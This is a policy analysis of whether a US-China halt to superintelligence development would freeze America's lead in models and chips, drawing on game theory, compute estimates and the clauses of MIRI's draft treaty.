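# Whether a halt to superintelligence would lock in the US lead and deter China from joining

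## Why a halt could favour the country that is ahead

Superintelligence is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Several groups want governments to stop anyone from building it for now, and most of their plans start with an agreement between the United States and China, where developers build most frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time). China is behind, and Muhammad Amir raised the resulting objection in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (Australian Institute of International Affairs, 2026) when he asked whether Beijing would pause while American firms held a lead.

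A halt here means an enforced international stop to work that advances AI towards superintelligence, lasting until developers can proceed safely. It goes further than pacing, which deliberately slows frontier development without stopping it. The fullest plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty text. It also cites a public statement of late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, that called for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

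Neither country can halt the development of superintelligence alone. Scher and colleagues guess that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They guess that if both countries paused without global enforcement, the next developer would catch up within a couple of years.

A halt needs China's agreement, and China would be the trailing state, meaning the country that is behind when the limit takes effect. A freeze at current levels preserves the leader's advantage, which gives the trailing state a reason to refuse. This is the trailing-power problem. The MIRI proposal lists nearly the opposite among its drawbacks, saying that it cedes the US technological lead. Both descriptions can be right, because a halt can preserve today's gap while denying the leader the further gains it hoped to build on that gap.

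### What a halt would and would not freeze

The US and China differ in the models they already have, the chips they own, their capacity to make more chips, and their know-how. If a halt freezes only one of these gaps, the others can still widen or narrow.

A ban on new training would leave each developer with the models it already had, so the leading country would keep its better models. The exception is open-weight models, which both countries could use because anyone can download and run their trained parameters.

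Chips supply most of the compute, or computing power, used to train and run AI, so they matter even when nobody is training new models. Analysts compare stocks of different chips in H100-equivalents, which rate each chip's performance against one Nvidia H100. The MIRI draft caps training runs by FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations they use, and puts large groups of chips under inspection, but it lets owners keep running permitted models. A country with more chips could therefore run more copies of its AI throughout the halt.

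Export controls, the US and allied rules restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, hold back Chinese chip production today. If a halt covers training but not chip-making, both countries' chip stocks will keep growing, and the compute gap between them may narrow or widen while their models do not advance.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how growing compute stocks affect a pause. In this model a follower advances at speed *a* + *δG*, where *a* is its own research, *G* is the capability gap, and *δ* is the share of the gap that it closes each month by picking up the leader's methods. The second term shrinks as the gap closes, so a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If both sides pause while compute doubles every six months, the follower could catch up by cheating in 8.6 months after one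 year of full compliance, and in 5.7 months after two, even though the capability gap has not changed. The inputs are assumptions, several of them borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the exact numbers of months mean little. The finding that a longer pause shortens the catch-up time seems robust, and it gives the leader its own reason to want an agreement to cover chips.

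Know-how is the hardest of these to freeze. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that if an agreement controls only compute, progress continues through data and algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. After three years at that rate, the same capability would need one twenty-seventh as many operations. These savings should matter most to whoever is short of chips, which is one way a halt on hardware alone could help the trailing state.

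### Why a state might refuse a deal that makes it safer

Even if a halt made both countries safer, China might reject it because of relative gains, meaning what a state gains or loses compared with its rival. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that because no higher authority protects states, they will refuse or abandon an arrangement that benefits a partner more, even when their own benefit is large. Grieco defined a state's utility as its own payoff minus *k* times the amount by which the partner's payoff exceeds it, where *k* measures how much the state minds the difference.

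*Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout 1992) tests Grieco's formula with numbers. If a state stands to get 25 and its partner 60, then with *k* at 0.7 the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 to the state, which accepts, but only just. With *k* at 1, the deal would be worth −10. Lieshout's main complaint is that the formula ignores what happens without a deal. A state may hate seeing an ally profit far more from an alliance and join anyway, because the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. This is a serious objection to applying Grieco's formula to a halt, since proponents of a halt say that the alternative is destruction.

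Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributed states' concern with relative gains to the constraints they face, whereas earlier writers had treated it as part of states' preferences. On that view, Beijing could object to an American lead without envying it if it expects that Washington could use the lead against it. Snidal (1991) found that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two competitors but matter much less among several. A halt negotiated mainly between Washington and Beijing is close to the two-competitor case.

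*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why states sometimes fail to reach a settlement. War is costly, so there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they fail is the commitment problem, in which a state may refuse a deal that benefits both sides because its rival could later use an advantage, such as a lead, to break or rewrite it.

In Fearon's model, state A's chance of winning a war is *p*₁ now and will rise to *p*₂. Once stronger, A will demand more, and nobody can hold it to an earlier promise. State B foresees this and attacks now if *δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)², where *c* is B's cost of war and *δ* (unrelated to Gan's) is the weight it puts on the next period relative to this one. Roughly, B fights when its coming decline is large compared with the cost of fighting. Both states understand each other's motives, and B attacks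 because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders ran a serious risk of war partly because they feared that Russian power would keep growing. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon describes a similar problem when the thing conceded is itself a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns feared Stalin would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

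Fearon's argument applies to a halt if "attack" is replaced with "race". The leader would keep its better models and larger supply of chips during the halt. It could restart from a stronger position, or threaten to, and ask for new terms. Even sincere American assurances would not solve this problem, because a later administration would face the same temptation. Washington worries in turn that China would build up chips during the halt and then break out of it. One remedy Fearon noted is for the stronger side to hand over or limit some of the sources of its strength.

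### A worked example

Invented numbers make it easier to see what the decision depends on. In this example, leading in superintelligence is worth 100 to the trailing state, a frozen second place 40, falling far behind 10, and catastrophe −200. The example assumes for now that a halt holds and removes the risk of catastrophe. Racing is worth the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

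| Chance of overtaking | Chance of falling far behind | Chance of catastrophe | Value of racing | Offered a freeze worth 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 0% | 37 | accepts |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 55 | refuses |
| 45% | 45% | 10% | 29.5 | accepts |

The last row is 45 + 4.5 − 20. Without any risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 10 plus 90 times the chance of overtaking, so the trailing state accepts the freeze if it thinks that chance is below one in three. A halt therefore becomes harder to negotiate as China grows more confident that it can overtake the US.

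Perceived danger gives China a strong reason to accept a halt. If China is equally likely to overtake the US or fall far behind, a catastrophe risk of just under 6% is enough to make it accept a halt it would otherwise refuse. But Chinese leaders have to believe the risk is real. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November 2026 that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion". The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down.

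The result also depends on how much the trailing state values second place. If second place is worth 60, the state accepts the freeze as long as its chance of overtaking is no more than 56%, again assuming no risk of catastrophe. If it is worth 20, the limit is 11%. The commitment problem lowers the value of the freeze. If there is a one-in-five chance that the leader will break it and leave the other side far behind, the freeze is worth 34, less than the 37 from racing in the first row, so a state that would have signed a reliable agreement refuses this one.

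More elaborate models give similar results. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between a frontrunner and a laggard, and finds that when the winner's advantage is smaller, a mutual pause can be stable even if losing control of AI would do less damage. It also finds that being sure superintelligence is possible encourages both sides to race if they do not consider catastrophe bad enough, because the laggard grows desperate and the frontrunner self-assured. Moderate uncertainty widens the range of conditions in which pausing is rational.

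Gan also has a payoff model in which both countries gain from a mutual pause. It assumes that each country keeps the same share of strategic control under a pause as it would have in an open race, which is half in the example. This assumption conflicts with the trailing-power problem. If the follower's share can be smaller under a pause, but Gan's other numbers stay the same (including a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race and 10% in a pause) and monitoring costs are left out, the follower prefers the pause unless its share under it falls below about 8%. A follower that believed those odds would therefore accept a very unequal pause, mostly because of the danger of racing and partly because a pause saves development costs. If a race carried the same 10% risk as a pause, the follower would need a share of about 33% to prefer the pause.

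### Whether the loser of a race wants to stop it

Some advocates of a pause think the objection has the incentives backwards. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, Scott Alexander (2026) has an imaginary supporter say of the Chinese that "they're losing the race, so their incentive to pause is stronger than ours". The worked example partly supports this, since a state with a 10% chance of overtaking gets 19 from racing and 40 from a freeze.

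*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company, working with the US government, builds a system that can automate almost all remote work, while the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips. China, which is behind, demands a halt and threatens war if development continues. The two governments then sign a mostly one-directional agreement, under which China checks that American development is moving slowly and perhaps receives older models or a share of the economic gains.

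Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion by argument. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, a rival that saw itself losing would have reason to sabotage or attack the project, and both sides would be better off with mutual restraint. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint as long as it believes the other will hold back too. Gan instead assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would rather advance secretly while the other waits. Katzke and Futerman allow for a rival that stays in the race without attacking because it thinks it is likely enough to win, and such a rival would also have the weakest reason to accept a freeze.

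The counter-argument therefore holds only if Chinese leaders believe that they are losing and will go on losing, and that the United States would keep to the agreement. A country that is behind but gaining has less reason to accept a halt, because the halt would stop it from catching up.

They must also think that falling far behind would be very bad, which depends on what they expect superintelligence to do. Chinese AI companies seem to jacquesthibs to take human-level AI seriously, but superintelligence much less so. If a late follower in AI does reasonably well, being far behind might be worth 30 instead of 10. Racing with a 30% chance of overtaking and no risk of catastrophe is then worth 51, and the trailing state rejects the freeze even though it would probably lose the race.

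## What a halt in late 2026 would fix in place: the US-China gap in models and chips

A halt in December 2026 would leave China a few months behind in models, with perhaps a seventh of America's compute. Whether each gap is growing or shrinking matters as much as its size. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with the G7 countries and their partners across eight layers of the AI industry. It rates the two sides at parity in models and the G7 side as dominant in chips and cloud computing.

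### How far behind Chinese models are

Analysts usually express the model gap in months. They take a strong Chinese or open-weight model and work out how much earlier a leading American or closed model reached the same level.

The research group Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests. The average gap in score was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

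The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026, when the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI. The British government's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older Chinese models and estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that they were four to seven months behind.

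The longest of the recent official estimates comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in April 2026 and reported a lag of about eight months. CAISI's method gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *d*. The chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(*d* − *θ*)), so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty matches its ability. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, then rescaled ability so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260.

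A difference of 460 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 12.5. On a task that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. A halt would preserve a difference of this kind, and "eight months behind" would no longer mean much because the leader would have stopped advancing.

Stanford's AI Index 2026 puts the American lead at 2.7%. This is a gap in test scores, which can't be converted into months without knowing how fast the scores were rising. The gap also depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on one mathematics competition, but they scored 44% and 78% on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language.

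### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of the gap differ in large part because developers could see some of the tests in advance. CAISI puts the lag at eight months for the same model that DeepSeek's own figures, from tests it selected, imply is about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests before it had results, and some of them are not public. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six on public ones. Developers may tune their models to well-known tests, or the questions may leak into the training data. Either way, the private results are probably the better guide to what a model can do on new work, and they show China further behind.

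Epoch AI and AISI compare open models with closed ones, while CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. The best open models are Chinese, so the comparisons overlap a good deal. But an open-versus-closed figure misses any Chinese model whose developer keeps the weights private, so it could make China look further behind than it is.

None of these estimates counts unreleased models. The leading American companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, and a ban on new training would let them keep those models. Chinese companies have unreleased work too. Z.AI, for example, has been training GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters. The gap at the time of a halt would probably be larger than the published figures, but outsiders can't say by how much.

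During a halt, the United States would also have wider access than China to the two countries' best released models, because Americans can use China's best open-weight models while the best American models are closed.

### How much compute each side has

Neither government publishes a count of the AI chips in its country, so researchers estimate the number from company accounts, customs records and court cases. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chips to H100-equivalents using each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

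ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chinese-made chips supply about 904,000 of these, legal imports 460,000 and smuggled chips 452,000. The remaining million or so are in foreign data centres that Chinese companies use remotely. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute China's models need, came to nearly the same total.

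The smuggling figure is especially uncertain. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news broke of a single plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median of 660,000 for all smuggling through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI also reported in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. This is fairly close to ChinaTalk's count, which, without the chips abroad, is 1.8 million, or 9% of its world total of 20 million.

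With a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, those shares would give the United States about 14 million and China 2 million. The stock has grown a lot since ChinaTalk wrote. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million in 2026, so the total may pass 40 million by the end of the year. If the shares have held, the United States would then have roughly 30 million and China 4 million. Both figures are rough extrapolations, and the ratio of about seven to one is more reliable than either.

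Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, nearly as many as the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts in all of China's data centres. Individual Chinese sites can also be small by US standards. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

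These comparisons may overstate America's advantage during a halt. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, which matters most for training. Running a finished model depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, counts as about 0.15 of an H100, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running models. If a halt stopped large training runs but let both countries keep using permitted models, China's chips would be somewhat more useful than their H100-equivalent ratings suggest.

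### Chinese chip production

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is 880,000, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Google's chips widen the American lead. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Google's shipments reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice Huawei's estimated output for the year.

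Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. One reason is that US export controls keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's newest processors, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the Taiwanese process that Nvidia's next generation of chips uses.

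For now, memory limits Huawei even more than processors do. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Chinese companies are only beginning to make it in quantity. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year, about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory and 750,000 will use slower memory. The other 500,000 or so depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before the US tightened export controls in December 2024, or that smugglers brought in. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year.

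Software holds Huawei back too. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

Until November, a Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could generally still rent them in another country. ChinaTalk counts a million H100-equivalents abroad, more than a third of its total for China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, blocked much of this renting with a rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said the aim was to prevent the use of remote computing to get around existing limits on physical shipments.

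Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires suppliers to get a licence for advanced chips that go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent headquartered there. The same applies to Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS fears that buyers will pass them on, but the rule excludes qualifying American-owned customers in those countries. The rule's effect will depend largely on how strictly BIS interprets "significant" and how many licences it grants.

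The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. This is a company's worst-case forecast, but it counts against ChinaTalk's view that distance makes overseas chips unsuitable for large training runs, since at least one leading developer seems to depend on them for new models.

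If Moonshot released models less often, its newest model would be further behind on average, even if each new model were as close to the leaders of the day as the last. Suppose each model is four months behind on the day of its release. If the company releases every six months, its newest model is ten months behind just before the next one arrives, and seven months behind on average. With a year between releases, the average rises by three months to ten. Other Chinese developers might release models in between, but those models would also fall further behind until they were replaced.

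The timing of a halt therefore matters to China. A halt that let Chinese companies keep renting chips abroad would leave China with about 50% more compute than a halt that began after the rule had cut them off.

### Whether China is catching up

The lag in models shows no clear trend. In cybersecurity, AISI found that it shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months more recently. Epoch AI's general measure rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. According to *How far behind are open models?*, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. The difference in ability can grow even if the lag stays the same, because the leaders make more progress in four months when they are moving faster.

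There are some reasons to expect the lag to grow. Chinese developers have relied partly on distillation, which means training a model on answers from a more capable one. A White House official said in July that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling American models and using banned Nvidia chips (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*), although Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. OpenAI and Anthropic have since made distillation harder. The Business Times' sources blame those safeguards for part of the delay to GLM-5.5, which Z.AI had planned to release in November, and say the new chip rule could push it into 2027. Chinese companies also have less money to spend. Epoch AI finds that the six leading ones earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together.

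Distillation can keep a developer close behind the leader by letting it learn from the leader's models, but it helps much less with getting ahead. A lag of a few months may therefore make China look more likely to overtake the US than it is, and Beijing should account for this when judging its chances in a race.

Most of the evidence suggests that the gap in chips is widening. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. Because each Nvidia generation is a larger step, Nvidia's advantage in performance per chip should grow from about 7 times now to 17.5 times next year. Total output also depends on memory. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia's output would be nearly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028, as Nvidia's advantage in usable memory supply falls from 73 times to 11. Nvidia's actual output this year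 is only about 25 times Huawei's, because Huawei also relies on stockpiles, smuggling and slower memory. Once the stockpile is gone, the gap could widen considerably before it narrows.

Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 under optimistic assumptions about memory production. Even that would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Huawei plans to connect 8,192 chips in one system to make up for weak individual chips, and a shortage of Nvidia hardware gives Chinese developers a reason to help improve Huawei's software. Both could make the gap smaller in practice than it looks from the chips' specifications.

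Washington could change the trend faster than Huawei can. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened some chip exports to case-by-case review, whereas the November rule tightened controls.

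Whether a freeze would hurt China depends on what it covers. A halt would stop China from closing the gap in models, which Chinese officials see as one or two releases. The gap in chips is likely to grow for several years, so officials who focus on chips might welcome a halt that stopped chip-making too. The chip trend probably matters more in a long race. Even so, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders with about a tenth of the world's compute, so a chip shortage may not hold them back as much as you would expect from the hardware figures. The worst arrangement for China would be a ban on new training while American chip production continued, because its models could not catch up and its share of compute would keep falling.

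| What each side would hold | Gap in late 2026 | Direction | Would a halt fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released models | China about 4 to 8 months behind | No clear trend since early 2025; may widen in 2027 | Yes |
| Unreleased models | Unknown, probably larger | Unknown | Yes, unless the agreement restricts their use |
| AI chips in the country | About 7 to 1 for the US (Epoch AI) | Probably widening | Only if it covers chip-making and sales |
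| Chips Chinese companies use abroad | About 1 million H100-equivalents before the November rule (ChinaTalk) | Shrinking if BIS enforces the rule | Only if the agreement protects access |
| Yearly chip output | Nvidia about 25 times Huawei (Epoch AI) | Widening, to about 100 times in 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | Only if it covers chip-making |
| Chip quality | Huawei 3 to 4 years behind (Epoch AI) | Steady in years, widening in performance | Only if it covers chip design and manufacture |

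## MIRI's draft US-China agreement: who would keep what

The MIRI draft comes close to the worst arrangement for China, because it bans new frontier training while the chip factories that supply American companies could keep running until the US and China agreed to limit them. However, the draft also gives China an equal say over every rule, which China has never had in any matter involving AI chips.

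Scher and colleagues published the draft agreement in November 2025 as fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They describe its numbers as best guesses that negotiators would revise. Most of the terms that determine who would keep what are in the articles, which appear in an appendix, and the paper's opening summary omits many of them.

### New models and old ones

The draft limits training by size, with a tighter limit for anyone who wants to train an existing model further.

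| Size of training run | Training a new model | Further training of a model that predates the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Needs American and Chinese approval | Needs American and Chinese approval |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Needs American and Chinese approval | Banned |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | Banned |

Training runs that need approval can start only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, agree in writing. The developer must report its code and data beforehand and can use only methods on an approved list. Exceptions are possible for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

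The limit would rule out new frontier training in both countries. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is four times the limit, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about five times the limit. Developers in either country could not train these models again in the same way. According to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4.

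The draft agreement would let people keep using the models that already exist. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. One reason they give for allowing continued use is that nobody could stop people from using models whose weights are public. That reason doesn't apply to closed models, which make up most of the American lead and run in data centres that inspectors would be visiting anyway. Scher and colleagues want people to keep those models because services like ChatGPT are useful.

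The commentary cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the START nuclear treaty of 1991 as precedents for setting a limit below what countries already have. Those treaties made the parties scrap ships and retire warheads. The MIRI draft also sets its limit below current levels, but it would not make the parties scrap any models.

The draft agreement treats released and unreleased models alike. A model counts as existing if its developer created it before the agreement took effect, so a stronger, unreleased American model would stay legal. This gives the leader a reason to finish its biggest training runs before the deadline. China could not demand a copy afterwards, because Article XIII denies members access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees.

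China could try to close the gap with the training that the draft allows. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a run at the limit could match R1 about 15 months after R1's release. R1 is nearly two years old, so a run at the limit today should match one of about 8 × 10^24 FLOP using early-2025 methods, which is twice the compute used for R1. Both countries could probably train a better model than R1 within the limit, though it would fall well short of the best models of late 2026.

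Catching up may be easier than that. The title of a December 2025 post on MIRI's governance blog suggests that the compute developers need to catch up might fall 60-fold a year. After one year at that rate, a training run at the limit would be equivalent to one of 6 × 10^25 FLOP. This would help China much more than the United States, which already has the better models. But the research ban is meant to stop such savings, and the list of approved training methods could leave out ones that China needs. Distillation would presumably have to be on the list, since the draft's definition of training methods includes generating data. Either government can veto changes to the list, so Washington could keep distillation off it.

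The US would therefore keep most of its lead in models, though a delay in signing could change this. Scher and colleagues let existing models run because, as of August 2025, those models did not clearly seem able to speed up work on superintelligence by much. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) said that once dangerous models exist, the line between permitted and prohibited has to move. An agreement signed in 2027 might have to restrict the use of the strongest models as well as the training of new ones. Most of the strongest models would be American, so a later agreement could take away part of the lead that the 2025 text protects.

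### Chips and the machines that make them

Any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to go into a declared and monitored site within 120 days. Each country would submit a register of its chips' locations, types and quantities and update it every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips, so the rule would not change the American advantage of about seven to one.

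The agreement would require China to give up more secrecy than the US. American companies like to announce their data centres, but outsiders can only estimate China's compute, partly because of smuggling. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Beijing would have to list these chips for a body that reports to Washington, and the articles do not specify whether China could keep them.

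Article VI presumes approval for sales of AI chips between members and denial for sales to anyone else. It is one of the few clauses that could shrink the American lead, since it could ease China's access to chips that US export controls now restrict. But the United States could still block those sales. The article doesn't require Washington to repeal its own licensing rules, and Washington could veto decisions by the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would approve sales and run the agreement from day to day. The agency would also track every new chip from the factory to the data centre, which should end most smuggling, so China would be exchanging an illegal supply for a legal one that the United States could cut off.

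This matters more the longer a halt lasts. AI chips are useful for only a few years, so each country would soon be running mostly on chips made during the halt. Suppose the United States received 72% of Nvidia's output, in line with its share of all compute added since 2022, and China had only Huawei's. At the 2026 rates Epoch AI estimates, the United States would get 16.6 million H100-equivalents a year and China 880,000. The ratio of US to Chinese compute would move from about 7 to 1 towards 19 to 1, even if everyone obeyed the rules. If China could buy chips freely, the ratio might fall instead.

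Scher and colleagues include an option for the two governments to cap world chip production, which is meant to stop a country from stockpiling chips and then rushing to build superintelligence. The cap would leave room to replace old chips and expand a little, but the draft sets no national shares. Replacing each country's worn-out chips one for one would keep the ratio of US to Chinese chips roughly where it is now.

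The draft is stricter about the machines that make chips. Both governments must agree to every sale, even to a member country, and must weigh the risk that the buyer will later withdraw. According to the commentary, chips wear out but factories go on producing for many years, so the concern is that a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then leave. This concern applies most obviously to China.

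Article VIII restricts research into better AI chips and better ways of making them. This would hurt Nvidia, which is otherwise likely to extend its lead over Huawei. The draft leaves a research division of the technical body to decide whether the restrictions also cover catching up, such as SMIC working out a process that Taiwan has used for years, or Chinese firms closing the gap in high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's main shortage. If the division decided that catching up was restricted research, and banned it, Chinese chips could stay three or four years behind for as long as the halt lasted, which the authors say might be decades.

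This and the rule on machines seem to be the parts of the draft most likely to lock in the US lead. The training limits would preserve a gap of only months, though they get more attention.

In return, China would gain power over the American chip supply that it lacks today. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept inspections without being a party to the agreement, as it does for nuclear material. Factories would have to stop making AI chips until the technical body accepted their monitoring arrangements, and China could veto that acceptance. Using the veto without good reason would probably end the agreement.

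### Research and know-how

Under the research ban, neither the United States nor China could legally pull further ahead. The ban covers methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Members could not fund, publish or teach banned work, at home or abroad. Scher and colleagues think policing this is feasible partly because it would involve so few people. They estimate that around 5,000 such people work at leading AI companies. The GPT-5 announcement listed 470 contributors and the DeepSeek-V3 paper listed 199. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and each country could place auditors in organisations it found worrying.

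American companies would keep their unpublished methods, and the ban on publishing would make those methods harder for Chinese developers to learn. But to do a training run above 10^22 FLOP, a company would have to let the technical body inspect its code, and Article X requires that body to pass everything it receives to both governments unfiltered. Each government would therefore learn some of the other country's methods, and the country that is ahead has more to lose from the exchange. Companies could protect their methods by doing no training of that size and only running the models they already have.

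Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. The technical body can demand copies of models from monitored runs. Article XIII bars sharing those models with other members, but Article X forbids the body to withhold relevant information from the United States or China. Scher and colleagues don't specify which article takes priority, so negotiators would have to.

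### Votes, inspections and leaving

The agreement is run by an Executive Council, which starts with two members, the United States and China. The Council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body can change some limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Other countries may join the Council later, although MIRI says it might stay at two members permanently.

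An equal vote benefits the country that is behind, because the United States could not raise the training limit, lift the research ban or declare the halt over without China's agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions for ending the halt might include a years-long record of success in alignment research (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and a single development project under global monitoring. If the two countries restarted development through a joint project, the earlier US lead would matter much less.

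But because the draft starts from today's models and chips, its consensus rule also preserves the American lead unless the United States votes to reduce it. China can stop the United States from racing ahead again, but it can't buy the machines it needs to catch up if the United States objects.

China would also have to worry that Washington might leave the agreement. This is Fearon's commitment problem, and Article XV addresses it on paper. A member can withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but during that year it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The United States has about seven times as many chips as China, so it would lose more by withdrawing legally.

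It is hard to see who would collect the chips. Scher and colleagues admit the difficulty and point to North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger methods that the draft does not require. Each country could have switches to permanently shut down the other's data centres, chips could stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences, or key data centres could be placed in third countries, which could seize them. A trailing state would probably value these methods more than anything in the withdrawal clause, because they would still work after the leading state changed its mind.

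If the agreement collapsed, the country with more chips would have an immediate advantage. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 does about 10^15 useful operations a second, so a million of them could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about 12 days. If China had one-seventh as many chips as the US and used the same share of them, it would need about 12 weeks.

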